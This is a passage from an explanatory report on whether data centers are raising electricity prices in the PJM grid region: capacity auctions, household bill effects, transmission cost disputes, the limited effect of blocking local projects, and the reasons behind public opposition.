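Supply has been shrinking while demand grows. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission blames rising prices on rapid growth in demand, particularly from data centers, combined with a long period in which old plants closed and new ones were slow to enter the market. It gives this explanation in its introduction to a study by the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics, published in September 2026, on whether the region will have enough power. Demand had not grown quickly in the region for nearly twenty years.

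Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, has also said that PJM is far behind in connecting new power plants to the grid. A finished plant can't sell its power in PJM without a connection, and an investor who can't predict the connection date has less reason to start building.

These explanations are compatible with the monitor's estimate, even if its percentages seem too high for other causes to matter much. In the earlier invented example, removing the 100 MW data center would bring the price back from $250 to $100. The price would also return to $100 if a 50 MW plant that closed had stayed open and offered its capacity for $100 or less. By the with-and-without method, the data center and the plant closure each caused the entire increase.

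Real auctions have the same problem. If the monitor attributes 57% of capacity costs to data centers, the other causes, tested the same way, may still account for more than 43%. The figure is a good estimate of how much less capacity would have cost without data centers, but it can't be used to split the total among causes.

#### Changed rules for crediting plants

PJM changed how it credits power plants just before the price jumped. Starting with the 2025/2026 auction, it based each type of plant's credit on how much that type helps when the grid is most likely to run short. Gas plants had failed in large numbers during a December 2022 winter storm, and many lost credit under the new method. A basic gas turbine counted for only 62% of its full output in that auction.

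When plants get less credit, PJM's reliability requirement also falls, because its formula includes the average credit. The rule change therefore raises the price only if credited supply falls by more than the requirement does. The change took effect in the same auction as the first big price increase, so comparing auctions before and after it can't separate its effect from that of data centers or plant closures. Isolating its effect would require rerunning the 2025/2026 auction under the old rules, with everything else unchanged.

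#### Inflated forecasts

PJM's customers are already paying for data centers that don't exist yet, some of which may never be built. The data center load in the auction forecasts rose from 7,927 MW for 2025/2026 to 21,470 MW for 2028/2029, or about 4,500 MW a year. In the first seven months of 2026, average demand from all customers rose by only about 2,060 MW over the previous year, according to Utility Dive.

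The forecasts could still be right. Most of the growth they predict is in future years, and construction may speed up. Lower use by other customers could also hide growth from data centers. Off-peak demand grew faster than peak demand (2.6% against 1.7%), as one would expect if customers that run day and night caused much of the growth.

The utilities' own forecasts provide stronger evidence. In July, PJM's board proposed a special "backstop" purchase of capacity to deal with the shortage, with an initial target of 6,800 MW, about as large as the shortfall in the latest auction. Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large loads, and by November analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If the new forecasts are right, much of the auction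 shortfall may have come from forecasts that were too high, but customers will still owe the auction price from June 2028.

Developers have reasons to ask for more power than they will use. They may apply to several utilities for one project and choose the one that can connect them soonest. Utilities can screen out some of these requests, for example by requiring a deposit, but they can't know which projects will find tenants and financing. But a forecast that is too low could leave PJM short of power when the data centers open.

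*PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction, arguing that going ahead could unnecessarily cost consumers billions of dollars. The monitor's $29.4 billion includes the cost of *forecast* data centers, so blaming inflated forecasts doesn't really conflict with blaming data centers. But inflated forecasts and actual data center demand need different solutions, because better forecasts would lower only the cost of data centers that never open.

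#### Market design

Stephen Greene and Frank Willey of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (2026) that prices spiked because the market drifted too far toward short-term (spot) prices, and that competition itself still works. This plausibly explains why a shortage costs customers so much, since long-term contracts protect buyers from auction prices. It explains why PJM ran short only if long-term contracts would have led investors to build more plants earlier, which may well be true, though auction results can't show this.

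### Did data centers cause the whole increase?

Higher capacity costs accounted for only 24% of the increase in PJM's wholesale power cost in the first quarter of 2026. Even if data centers caused all of that part, they can't reasonably be blamed for the whole 76% increase, because it also reflected gas prices during a winter storm.

Some news coverage of other periods has made the same kind of mistake. E&E News' *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* (2026) attributed that year's entire increase to current and planned data centers. But CAPS figures show that energy rose by $16.00 per megawatt-hour in 2025 and capacity by only $9.33. Duprey's *The AI Boom's Hidden Cost* (October 2026) told investors that the force behind PJM's rising prices had "nothing to do with weather or fuel costs anymore." But fuel accounted for 35% of the increase in real-time energy prices in the first half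 of 2026. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* (2026) was more careful despite its headline, reporting that the monitor had attributed the rise in capacity costs *in part* to projected data center demand.

The January storm ended in days and energy prices fell back by March, but PJM has already set capacity prices at the cap through May 2029. Customers will pay those prices whether the next three winters are cold or mild. Dismissing the problem because data centers were "only 9%" of wholesale costs, or because January was cold, is therefore just as misleading.

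## How much do data centers add to household bills, and would blocking one lower them?

Data centers add roughly $9 a month to a typical PJM household's electricity bill through the capacity market, though the amount varies a lot between states and utilities. Blocking one data center would not noticeably lower anyone's bill, and would not lower bills at all while the capacity price stays at its cap.

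### How wholesale costs reach a household

PJM's capacity price changes on June 1, when a new delivery year starts. How quickly and fully the change reaches household bills depends on how the utility gets its power.

New Jersey's utilities buy power for most households through a state auction every February. Each auction covers a third of what households and small businesses will need over the next three years, so at any time customers are paying for contracts from three different auctions. This softens sudden price changes but makes them last longer. The utilities pass on the cost without profit, according to the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2026).

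Pennsylvania households that don't choose an electricity supplier pay their utility's default supply price, called the Price to Compare, which most large utilities reset every June 1 and December 1. Only 21.7% of residential customers were buying from a competing supplier in June 2026, according to PAPowerSwitch's *Monthly Update* (2026), so the default price is a good guide to what most people pay.

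In Virginia, by contrast, most households buy from a utility that owns power plants, usually Dominion, and state regulators set rates that cover the utility's costs. The utility pays PJM's capacity price to serve its customers but also receives that price for its own plants, so a price increase largely cancels out. For this reason, PJM notes that the $16.4 billion in charges from its latest auction is not the total cost to customers. Virginians can still pay for data centers, because the utility may build plants and lines to serve the centers and ask regulators to let it recover part of the cost from households.

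### How much bills have risen since June 2025

New Jersey had one very large increase and then almost none.

| Utility | Change in average monthly bill, June 2025 | Change in average monthly bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic City Electric | +$28 (17%) | +$0.22 (0.1%) |
| JCP&L | +$22 (20%) | +$2.23 (1.6%) |
| PSE&G | +$26 (17%) | –$3.23 (–1.8%) |
| Rockland Electric | +$25 (18%) | –$1.17 (–0.7%) |

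The 2025 figures come from CBS News' *New Jersey customers will pay over $20 more per month*. Both columns assume a home that uses about 650 kilowatt-hours a month. Utility Dive reported that the president of the state's utility board said PJM's capacity auction was the main cause of the 2025 increase.

The capacity price rose another 22% in June 2026, but two of the four utilities' bills fell. New contracts raise bills only if they cost more than the ones they replace, and the expiring contracts had probably been expensive too. Months earlier, PSE&G had predicted a nearly flat bill if energy and other supply costs stayed about the same, according to NJBIZ's *Auction prices spike*. The 2026 figures don't include the bill credits that New Jersey's governor ordered in January.

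In Pennsylvania, the increase came in steps. The table shows the default supply price in cents per kilowatt-hour, from Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission announcements (2024) and the commission's list for June 2026, which includes estimates for PECO and Duquesne Light.

| Utility | December 2024 | Just before June 2026 | June 2026 | Increase since December 2024 | Extra cost of 800 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
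| PECO | 9.27 | 11.02 | 11.57 | 25% | $18 |
| Met-Ed | 11.01 | 12.97 | 13.95 | 27% | $24 |
| Duquesne Light | 10.85 | 13.75 | 14.14 | 30% | $26 |

These increases have several causes, including higher energy prices. Another Pennsylvania utility, PPL Electric, attributes about $20 a month of its average residential customer's recent increases to PJM's capacity prices (*Rate Information*). By the market monitor's figures, data centers account for about 70% of the rise in capacity costs between early 2025 and the first half of 2026, which would be about $14 of that $20.

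In Illinois, ComEd and Ameren customers pay supply prices 29% to 50% higher than two years ago, according to Sherman. Ameren's customers are outside PJM, and their grid operator's capacity price also rose steeply.

Delivery charges have also gone up, for reasons that may have little to do with data centers. PECO raised its delivery rates in 2025, and its profits rose by nearly 50% that year, according to WHYY's *PECO bills will rise by about $5 on average starting June 1*. WHYY also found that PECO bills have risen faster than inflation for five years but are similar to those of a decade ago after adjusting for inflation.

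### A household example

The market monitor estimates that data centers add $11.11 per megawatt-hour to capacity costs, or about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If utilities passed this cost on evenly, a home using 800 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more a month, or $107 a year. The 650-kilowatt-hour home in the New Jersey table would pay $7.22 more a month, about 4% of PSE&G's June 2026 bill of $180.

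Utilities don't pass it on evenly, though. Suppliers pay for capacity according to how much power their customers use in the hours when the grid is most strained, and homes with air conditioning use a lot in those hours. At the 2025/2026 price for most of PJM, $269.92 per megawatt-day, each kilowatt of capacity cost about $8.20 a month. If serving a home takes 1.5 kilowatts of capacity, that comes to about $12 a month. If it takes 2.5 kilowatts, it's about $21, even if the two homes use the same amount of electricity over the month. Applying the monitor's estimate that data centers account for 57% of capacity costs gives about $7 for the first home and $12 for the second. (Many utilities average these costs across all their residential customers, so the two neighbors may actually pay the same rate.)

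The added cost also varies by location. In the Baltimore area, the 2025/2026 capacity price was $466.35, according to Inside Climate News' *Consumer Watchdog Accuses Regional Grid Operator of Overcharging Marylanders for Power*. That was 73% higher than in most of PJM. A home in Virginia whose utility owns its power plants may pay much less than $9. The $9 excludes whatever data centers add to energy and transmission costs.

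### Evidence that data centers lowered rates before 2025

Hurdle reported in *Pennsylvania Activists Urge Lawmakers to Help Curb Soaring Electric Bills* (2026) that the data center industry denies being the cause of higher consumer costs, and there is serious research to support it. Watten, Bistline and Blanford estimated in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) that data centers slightly *reduced* average US residential rates from 2015 to 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry.

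The explanation is that a large part of an electricity bill pays for things that cost the same however much power people use, such as poles, substations and plants that the utility has already built. Regulators set rates to recover these costs, so the average price is roughly:

average price = total cost of the system ÷ electricity sold

A hypothetical utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. It has $1 billion in annual fixed costs and pays $40 per megawatt-hour for power, so its average price is $140 per megawatt-hour. A new data center adds 1 million megawatt-hours to its annual sales. If the utility can serve the data center with existing equipment, the average price falls to about $131. If it needs new equipment costing $150 million a year, the average price rises to about $145. The average price stays at $140 if the new equipment costs $100 million a year.

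#### Why the study used a highway plan from 1947

Simply comparing electricity prices in states with many and few data centers would be misleading. Developers look for cheap electricity, so data centers could cluster in low-cost states without having made power cheaper there. The comparison could also make data centers appear to raise prices if they are drawn to utilities that connect customers quickly and those utilities also spend more.

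The study addresses this with an *instrumental variable*, something that affects where data centers go but has no other effect on electricity prices. The instrument is the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables tend to run along interstates, and data centers tend to locate near fiber. The planners could not have taken 2020 electricity prices into account.

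The calculation first predicts each state's data center capacity from its planned highway mileage, along with population, economic output, residential electricity sales, region and year. It then tests whether states with more predicted capacity had higher or lower residential prices. Using predicted rather than actual capacity is meant to remove the part of the pattern that comes from developers seeking out cheap power.

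The paper's main result is that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%. The paper also reports that doubling capacity lowers them by 3.5%, but its formula implies about 2.4%, because the effect isn't proportional for changes this large. It estimates that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average customer's rates by 6%, but that estimate uses the result for the whole decade. The separate result for 2019 to 2024 is half as large, which would make the reduction about 3%.

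#### How reliable is this result?

The statistical evidence against a large average *increase* is fairly good. The 95% confidence interval for the main result is entirely below zero, even after accounting for the fact that highway mileage predicts data center capacity only moderately well. Results were similar when Watten and colleagues left out California or controlled for new wind, solar and gas plants. But the effect was zero in a test of year-to-year changes, which Watten and colleagues suggest is because the savings take time to appear.

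The study's weakest point is its assumption that highway mileage has no other connection to electricity prices. A state with a lot of planned highway for its population is probably large and sparsely populated, and it may have cheap land and good sites for power plants. The study compares states within the same region, which helps but leaves few comparisons. Virginia, for instance, is compared only with North and South Carolina. California, Texas, Florida and New York are each a region of their own, so highway mileage can't be used to estimate data centers' effect there.

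The industry also cites a 2025 article by Ryan Wiser and colleagues, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. According to Watten and colleagues, Wiser's team found that states where electricity use grew tended to have smaller price increases than average. This fits the idea that growth spreads fixed costs over more electricity use, but it is a correlation, and growing businesses may prefer states where power is cheap.

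### Does this conflict with what happened in PJM?

The two sets of evidence mostly don't conflict, because they describe different conditions. The study's data end in 2024, and PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. Before then, PJM had plenty of spare capacity. For 2021/2022, it had reserves of 21.5% against a target of 14.7%. For 2028/2029, it has 14.7% against a target of 20% (PJM has since changed how it credits plants, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable). When a system has spare equipment, new customers spread its costs across more people, but when equipment is short, they drive up prices.

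The invented utility above paid $40 per megawatt-hour for power both before and after the data center arrived, but in PJM a new customer can raise the price for everyone else. If the data center raised the utility's power price by $9.09, to $49.09, the saving would disappear. The market monitor's estimate for PJM is an increase of $11.11.

Watten and colleagues recognize in a footnote that where utilities buy power in a market and have no long-term contracts, a large rise in demand that increases market prices also increases what customers pay for existing generation. They also warn that their result could reverse if there are supply problems, such as the current backlog of orders for gas turbines, or if utilities prepare for data centers that they never serve.

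The study is also poorly suited to detecting a cost spread across 13 states, because it mainly tests whether a state's own data centers affect its own prices. If data centers in Virginia raise capacity prices in New Jersey, that test will miss most of the effect. A separate test for effects on neighboring states was too imprecise to be informative.

The study is therefore good evidence that data centers don't always raise rates, but weak evidence about their effect on rates in PJM since mid-2025. If developers eventually build enough power plants, data centers could again help spread fixed costs in PJM.

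### Who pays for the new transmission lines?

Transmission hardly contributed to the jump in wholesale costs in early 2026, but it will add more to costs as PJM's recently approved lines are built. Maryland is the clearest example because it is next to Northern Virginia's data centers.

In May 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (OPC), a state agency that represents residential utility customers, filed a complaint with FERC challenging PJM's cost rules. In three recent rounds of planning, PJM approved about $22 billion in transmission projects and assigned $2 billion of the cost to Maryland. According to OPC (2026), data centers outside the state are the main reason for these projects. Maryland customers will pay the $2 billion over decades, with $1.6 billion due in the first ten years. *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules* puts the average residential customer's share at about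 $345 over ten years, or just under $3 a month.

A study for the agency projects that transmission lines built between 2031 and 2035 will cost Maryland another $5.4 billion. The state's customers took on $7.1 billion in transmission costs over the previous twenty years.

PJM spreads half the cost of its largest transmission lines across the whole region according to each area's peak demand. It divides the other half according to how much its models predict each area's customers will use the new line. About $0.7 billion of Maryland's $2 billion comes from the first half and $1.3 billion from the second, so ending the region-wide sharing would remove only about a third of Maryland's cost. Most of the dispute is about whether people who use a line should pay for it when someone else's demand made it necessary.

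PJM's *Motion to Dismiss, Conditional Motion to Intervene, and Answer* (2026) defends charging the cost of new transmission lines to those who benefit from them. PJM used to charge the areas whose power flows overloaded a line, and FERC found that method unfair. Several customers might use up the room on a line, but PJM could charge the whole upgrade to the one that pushed it over the limit. The old method also fixed each area's share permanently, even though a line can last 40 years or more. PJM now updates each area's usage share every year, so it should grow as data centers open there. PJM also points out that data centers aren't the only reason for new lines, since power plant closures change power flows too.

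These are good reasons not to return to the old method, but they don't fully answer Maryland's complaint, because its customers may make some use of a line that nobody would have built for them. Still, Maryland's $1.6 billion probably overstates the cost of data centers, since it includes the state's full share of all the projects, and some of that work may have been necessary anyway.

PJM also argues that Maryland filed its complaint against the wrong party, because only the transmission line owners have the right to propose changes to this cost-sharing method. The Maryland agency had added those companies to its complaint in May.

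States can't easily fix the problem themselves. Maryland can decide how to divide its share among its own customers, but it can't send part of the bill to Virginia. In a hypothetical example from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*, a 200-megawatt data center needs $232 million in transmission work, and other customers pay $15 million of the $36 million first-year cost. Consumer advocates from Ohio and Delaware and the Illinois attorney general joined the office's filing, which responded to a June order in which FERC told PJM to show that states can see which transmission costs come from data centers. The order doesn't directly address the large regional lines in Maryland's complaint, according to Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*.

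### Would blocking a data center lower local bills?

Sherman, of the Citizens Utility Board, argues that blocking a local data center would not lower household bills. The group supports local control over where data centers go, but points out that customers share delivery costs across a utility's whole territory and capacity costs across many states. Residents of a town that rejects a data center therefore still help pay for those built elsewhere.

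Blocking one data center would have made little difference in PJM's auction for 2028/2029. If a county had blocked a 300-megawatt project before the auction, and PJM had removed all 300 megawatts from its forecast, the reliability requirement would have fallen by 282 megawatts, because each megawatt of forecast peak adds 0.9401 megawatts to the requirement. But the price was at the cap of $325 per megawatt-day and PJM was 6,831 megawatts short, so it would still have been 6,549 megawatts short. The table assumes that power plants would have made the same offers in every case.

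| Removed from the forecast | Drop in requirement | Remaining shortfall | Capacity price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 MW | 6,831 MW | $325 (cap) |
| One 300 MW project | 282 MW | 6,549 MW | $325 (cap) |
| Ten projects | 2,820 MW | 4,011 MW | $325 (cap) |
| 25 projects | 7,051 MW | None | At or near the cap |
| All 21,470 MW of data centers | 20,184 MW | None | Much lower |

Blocking one project would have reduced the shortfall by 4%. That would have made outages slightly less likely, but it wouldn't have lowered the price, because PJM would still have bought all the capacity it could get at $325. Other customers' bills could even have risen by a few cents a month, because there would have been one fewer large customer to share the cost.

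Blocking about 25 such projects would close the gap, but might not lower the price. PJM estimates that buying enough capacity to meet the full requirement would have cost another $0.8 billion, or about $325 per day for each missing megawatt. Once the gap was closed, further cuts in demand would start to save money. Removing all the data centers would have saved the $6.3 billion that the market monitor attributes to them.

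PJM also simulated the auction without a price cap. The price came out at $554.72 for most of the region and $776.69 in ComEd's part of Illinois. The total cost was $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than in the real auction. The higher price brought in only 77 more megawatts, because nearly every plant that could commit for the whole year had already done so at $325 or less. (PJM notes that sellers might have made different offers if there had been no cap.)

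This simulation shows how blocking data centers could affect the market without saving households anything. Because the cap already limited the price to $325, customers would have paid the same amount even if opponents had blocked enough projects to lower the uncapped price from $555 to $325.

#### What if there were no cap?

The cap covers only auctions held through the end of 2026, which set prices until May 2030. A large project that a county rejects today might not have opened until around then, so blocking it could affect prices more in later years than it does now.

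Even without a cap, blocking a single project would save each household little. If it lowered the simulated price by 1%, customers across the region would save about $280 million a year, but a household that takes 2.5 kilowatts of capacity to serve would save about 42 cents a month. The 1% is only an illustration, since the real effect would depend on the slope of PJM's demand curve at that point. Households two states away would save about as much as the residents who opposed the project at county hearings.

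The developer may also move the project to another county in PJM, which would leave the region's capacity requirement about the same. Prices would fall only if the project left PJM, was canceled, or came with its own new power supply.

Blocking data centers could do more if many places did it at once, but region-wide decisions can have the same effect much faster. On December 2, Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reported that consumer advocates from five states had asked FERC to postpone the December 9 auction. PJM wants to go ahead, arguing that the price cap already protects customers and that a delay would be disruptive. Removing 7,500 megawatts of unlikely projects from the forecast would reduce the capacity requirement by about as much as 25 successful local campaigns would.

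Blocking a data center can also affect local delivery charges. If the utility would have to build a substation for the project and the data center wouldn't cover the cost, blocking it would save the utility's other customers money, but they would lose money if the data center would have helped pay for existing wires. The utility normally spreads the effect over its whole territory, so the town that made the decision gets only a small part of it.

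### What the host community gets

A county that hosts a data center gets a much larger share of the tax revenue than of the electricity costs. Virginia counties can tax a data center's computers as well as its land and buildings, and Loudoun County relies on this money for a large part of its budget. Neighboring counties get none of it, though their residents share the costs of the same regional power market.

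At $107 per home, residents of a county with 100,000 homes pay about $10.7 million a year for the effect of all the region's data centers on capacity prices, whether or not any are in the county. Rejecting one project would save them nothing while the price is at the cap, and about $500,000 a year in the example without a cap. A 300-megawatt data center typically costs billions of dollars to build and equip, so even a low tax rate could bring in several times that saving, unless the county waives the tax to attract the developer.

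Jobs are a weaker argument for hosting a data center. Most of the jobs are in construction and end when the building opens, and some will go to workers from elsewhere. A finished data center employs few people for its size.

Turning down a data center does almost nothing to protect a county's residents from higher electricity bills, and the county gives up the tax revenue. For the county to benefit from accepting one, that revenue still has to outweigh the noise, the loss of land and what the county spends on roads and services.

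## Are rising electricity bills the reason people object?

Rising electricity bills are one reason people object to data centers, but probably not the main one. Opponents mention water, energy use and pollution more often than bills, and many people in states where PJM's prices have no effect also oppose data centers. Bills come up more in election campaigns than in residents' explanations, perhaps because higher bills affect people across a whole state, not just those who live close enough to a data center to hear it.

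### Evidence that bills matter

The timing is consistent with rising bills driving opposition, but people were already uneasy about electricity before their bills went up. When Change Research (2026) asked voters in March 2025 to describe their concerns in their own words, energy demand came up most often. About half of voters supported a local data center at that time. PJM's higher capacity price took effect in June 2025, and by April 2026 support had halved.

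By November 2025, 66% of Americans expected a large data center in their area to raise electricity prices and only 8% expected it to lower them, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Even small increases may reduce support. Nearly a third of supporters in POLITICO's January poll said they would change their minds over an extra $5 a month, and data centers already add about $9 to a typical PJM household's bill.

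Residents and activists in PJM states have linked data centers to rising electricity bills. Fortune (2025) reported that Virginians feared paying for the power lines and plants that data centers need, and that an Indiana consumer group had calculated a 17.5% rise in household utility bills in a year. Hurdle reported that Pennsylvania activists asked lawmakers in June 2026 for help with electric bills that they linked to data centers.

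People can act on this belief whether or not it is accurate. According to *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel 2026), Rutgers University researchers spent a year studying that question and concluded "mostly not yet." The market monitor's estimate, however, implies that a typical New Jersey home already pays about $7 a month because of data centers. Some news coverage has exaggerated the effect. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* reported in August 2026 that utility bills had risen by up to 76%, but that figure was the increase in *wholesale* costs. It came out too late to affect Gallup's 71% result, but it could have influenced later polls.

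#### The November 2025 elections

Power costs were central to several elections five months after bills jumped. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" for the grid. Mikie Sherrill, whose proposals included making data centers help fund grid improvements, won in New Jersey. In Georgia, two Democrats unseated Republicans on the commission that sets utility rates, one of whom had complained of "sweetheart deals" for big technology companies. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) described all three results as early signs of a new political issue, but noted that no exit poll had yet shown whether data centers affected votes.

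Opposition to President Trump is also a simpler explanation for these results. Exit polls in Virginia and New Jersey found that Trump was a factor for many voters, and more of them were voting to oppose him than to support him, according to CBS News (2025). Georgia's result suggests that electricity rates can hurt incumbents, but Georgia is outside PJM, so its result isn't evidence about PJM's auctions.

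The most specific claim comes from John McAuliff, a Democrat who narrowly beat a Republican incumbent in a Virginia legislative race. Quartz (2026) reported that he attributed his win partly to frustration over utility costs linked to Loudoun County's data centers. McAuliff isn't a neutral judge of why he won, but he had presumably talked to a lot of voters.

### What opponents and supporters say

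In April 2026, Gallup asked members of its online panel to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a local data center. Half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land they wanted used for something else. A similar share mentioned economic harm. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself.

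The economic category includes higher utility bills, the general cost of living, and public money spent on construction, so fewer than about 20% of opponents mentioned bills directly. That figure may understate concern about bills, since some of the people who mentioned energy use were probably thinking of what it would cost them. But even if all of them were, and none had also given an economic reason, the total would still be under 40%.

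Other surveys with open-ended questions had similar results. In an August survey of 1,000 adults by University of Massachusetts researchers, 28% raised environmental harm and 15% raised quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In the National Security Institute's June survey, opponents most often used the words "water," "resources" and "environment." "Water" and "power" were the top two words among both Republicans and Democrats, though "power" could refer to electricity bills, the grid or a new gas plant.

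People may not have one main reason for objecting. The institute also asked people how much each of five factors had influenced them: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and the development of AI. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents had considered all five.

In Gallup's April survey, two-thirds of data center supporters gave economic reasons, with 55% mentioning jobs and 13% tax revenue. Building trades unions make the same case. Their members often go to packed council meetings and answer complaints that company executives rarely address, according to Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*.

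### Are people who worry about energy costs more opposed?

People who are asked why they oppose data centers may not know what changed their minds. Another approach is to check whether people who worry about energy costs are more likely to be opposed.

Rising electricity bills are a reason people object, but only a minor one. In Gallup's March survey, 73% of people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The gap was much wider for worry about the environment, at 78% against 52%. If worry about energy caused the entire 8-point gap, eliminating that worry would lower opposition only from 71% to 65%. Under the same assumption, eliminating worry about the environment would lower opposition to 52%.

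Neither gap reliably measures cause and effect. Democrats tend to worry more about the environment and to oppose data centers more strongly, so party loyalty could explain some of the 26 points. The energy question was also broad enough to include people worried about gasoline prices.

Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard professor of government, designed a more careful test, a survey of 1,000 Americans that YouGov conducted in November 2025. It asked what a large facility nearby would do to electricity prices, pollution, long-term jobs, economic growth and quality of life, and whether people would support building one. Harvard's Salata Institute reported that those who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than those who thought it would raise them.

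However, people who expect higher prices also tend to expect other harms, so a simple comparison attributes to prices some opposition that is due to concerns about pollution or traffic. When Ansolabehere compared people with similar views on the other four effects, the link between prices and support fell by about half. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other effect, and the rest, including prices, mattered about equally.

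This is the best evidence against bills as the main motive, but only about 80 people in the survey expected prices to fall, so the 36-point figure is imprecise. Respondents may also have counted having less money after paying the electric bill as part of "quality of life," in which case the adjustment removed some of the effect it was meant to measure. On the other hand, people who already disliked data centers may have answered every question about them negatively, and then even the halved effect would be too large. The survey also took place when the public was still evenly divided.

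### Opposition inside and outside PJM

If PJM's prices were the main reason people object, opposition should be highest in PJM's territory. This is a useful test because a study by the consultancy Charles River Associates found that data centers had generally not raised retail rates in the United States, except in parts of PJM, according to Dayton Daily News' *Data centers driving up regional electric costs, study finds*.

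Gallup's regional results don't show the pattern expected if rising bills drove opposition. Opposition was 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. Bills rose steeply in New Jersey and at most of Pennsylvania's large utilities, yet the East, which includes both states, was less opposed than the Midwest or South. This is weak evidence, though, because PJM has territory in all three of those regions and each region's result could be off by 6 or 7 points.

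State polls are a little more helpful. The results in the table come from Pluribus News.

| State | In PJM? | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Yes | 55% | 27% |
| Maine | No | 72% | not reported |
| South Dakota | No | 51% | 30% |
| California | No | 47% | 24% |
| Georgia | No | 47% | not reported |

Ohio is in the middle to upper part of the range, and Maine is far above it. The pollsters asked different questions, so a difference of a few points means little, but people clearly oppose data centers even where PJM's capacity prices don't apply.

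Rising bills also don't easily explain opposition in Virginia. The share of Virginia voters comfortable with a local data center fell by about half between 2023 and 2026, even though their utilities' own power plants largely shield most of them from the capacity price. Their bills can still rise for other reasons, though, and they see far more data centers than people elsewhere do.

PJM's prices also can't explain most of the national change in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition rose 12 points nationally. A fifth of Americans live in PJM's territory, so opposition there would have had to rise by about 60 points to cause that increase alone, which is impossible if it started near the national figure of 49%. Higher bills elsewhere could still have contributed, since utilities outside PJM have raised rates too.

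In Change Research's April 2026 poll, opposition to data centers was 12 points higher for people's local area than for the country as a whole, and higher still near their homes. But a data center in PJM affects the capacity price about equally whether it is next door or two states away. Something local other than bills must therefore account for much of the difference in opposition, unless people wrongly believe that a nearby data center raises their bills more than a distant one.

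### Water, noise, farmland and secrecy

Residents' reasons for objecting can differ from politicians'. In Hilliard, Ohio, a suburb of Columbus, Amazon is building data centers beside a playground and close to an elementary school. One mother told The Washington Post that she could no longer see deer in the trees and farmland next to the park, and that her friend could now hear the highway from home. In the same article, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds*, Ohio's Democratic candidates for governor and senator talked about who should pay for the electricity.

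OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular — and could be a tipping point* (2026) describes long public meetings where people also raised noise, pollution and water use. Some cities had to hold these meetings outdoors to fit everyone in. In rural areas, Levy found that worries about drought, polluted farmland and the loss of fields had united conservative ranchers and farmers with left-leaning environmental groups. Heatmap compared a dispute over a possible Amazon site in Clinton County, Ohio, where farms cover nearly all of the land, to earlier fights there over solar farms. Solar farms don't push up the capacity price, so the similarity suggests people were trying to protect the land.

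Secrecy makes opposition worse. Heatmap reported that officials in one county would not confirm whether a project was for Amazon, partly because a commissioner had signed a non-disclosure agreement. An activist then published emails that he said pointed to the company, in a video that went viral. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep a project quiet, such as stopping landowners from raising their prices, but residents who learn about it late may reasonably wonder what else they haven't been told.

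#### The Reddit study

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, tried to measure these complaints by collecting 798 Reddit posts about data centers, along with 102,328 comments. The posts covered more than a decade and ended in January 2026. An AI model, DeepSeek v3.1, labeled each post as for, against or neither, and briefly explained each label. It labeled 31% against and 12% for. Software then grouped the explanations for the opposing posts by content.

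| Subject of the opposing posts | Share |
|---|---|
| Use of scarce water and electricity | 43% |
| Disputed approvals and secrecy | 34% |
| Political opposition, such as calls for a pause in construction | 13% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 8% |

Secrecy is much more prominent in these posts than in Gallup's survey, and the group of posts closest to a complaint about bills is the smallest. But the groups overlap. "Electricity" was among the leading words in three of the four, so posts about cost could be in any of those three.

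The study is better for identifying complaints than for counting how many people hold them. Reddit users are not a representative sample of Americans, and some of the posts were about Canadian projects. Only about 240 posts were against data centers, and one person could have written several. Koyama and colleagues also instructed the model to count any post that raised concerns about water, electricity or financial burdens as opposition, which probably enlarged the biggest group. To check the labels, two engineers read 300 posts. The model's labels agreed with theirs fairly well, though less well than the engineers' labels agreed with each other (0.66 against 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

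The most popular posts were also unrepresentative. They contained a lot about Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for a pause in construction, and very little about water. Seven posts mentioning Sanders drew about 60,000 upvotes and comments in total.

#### Distrust of AI companies

In focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, participants called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works," and some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. Telling participants that data centers support GPS and Netflix didn't help much, because those services already worked fine. Buchanan described the groups at an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

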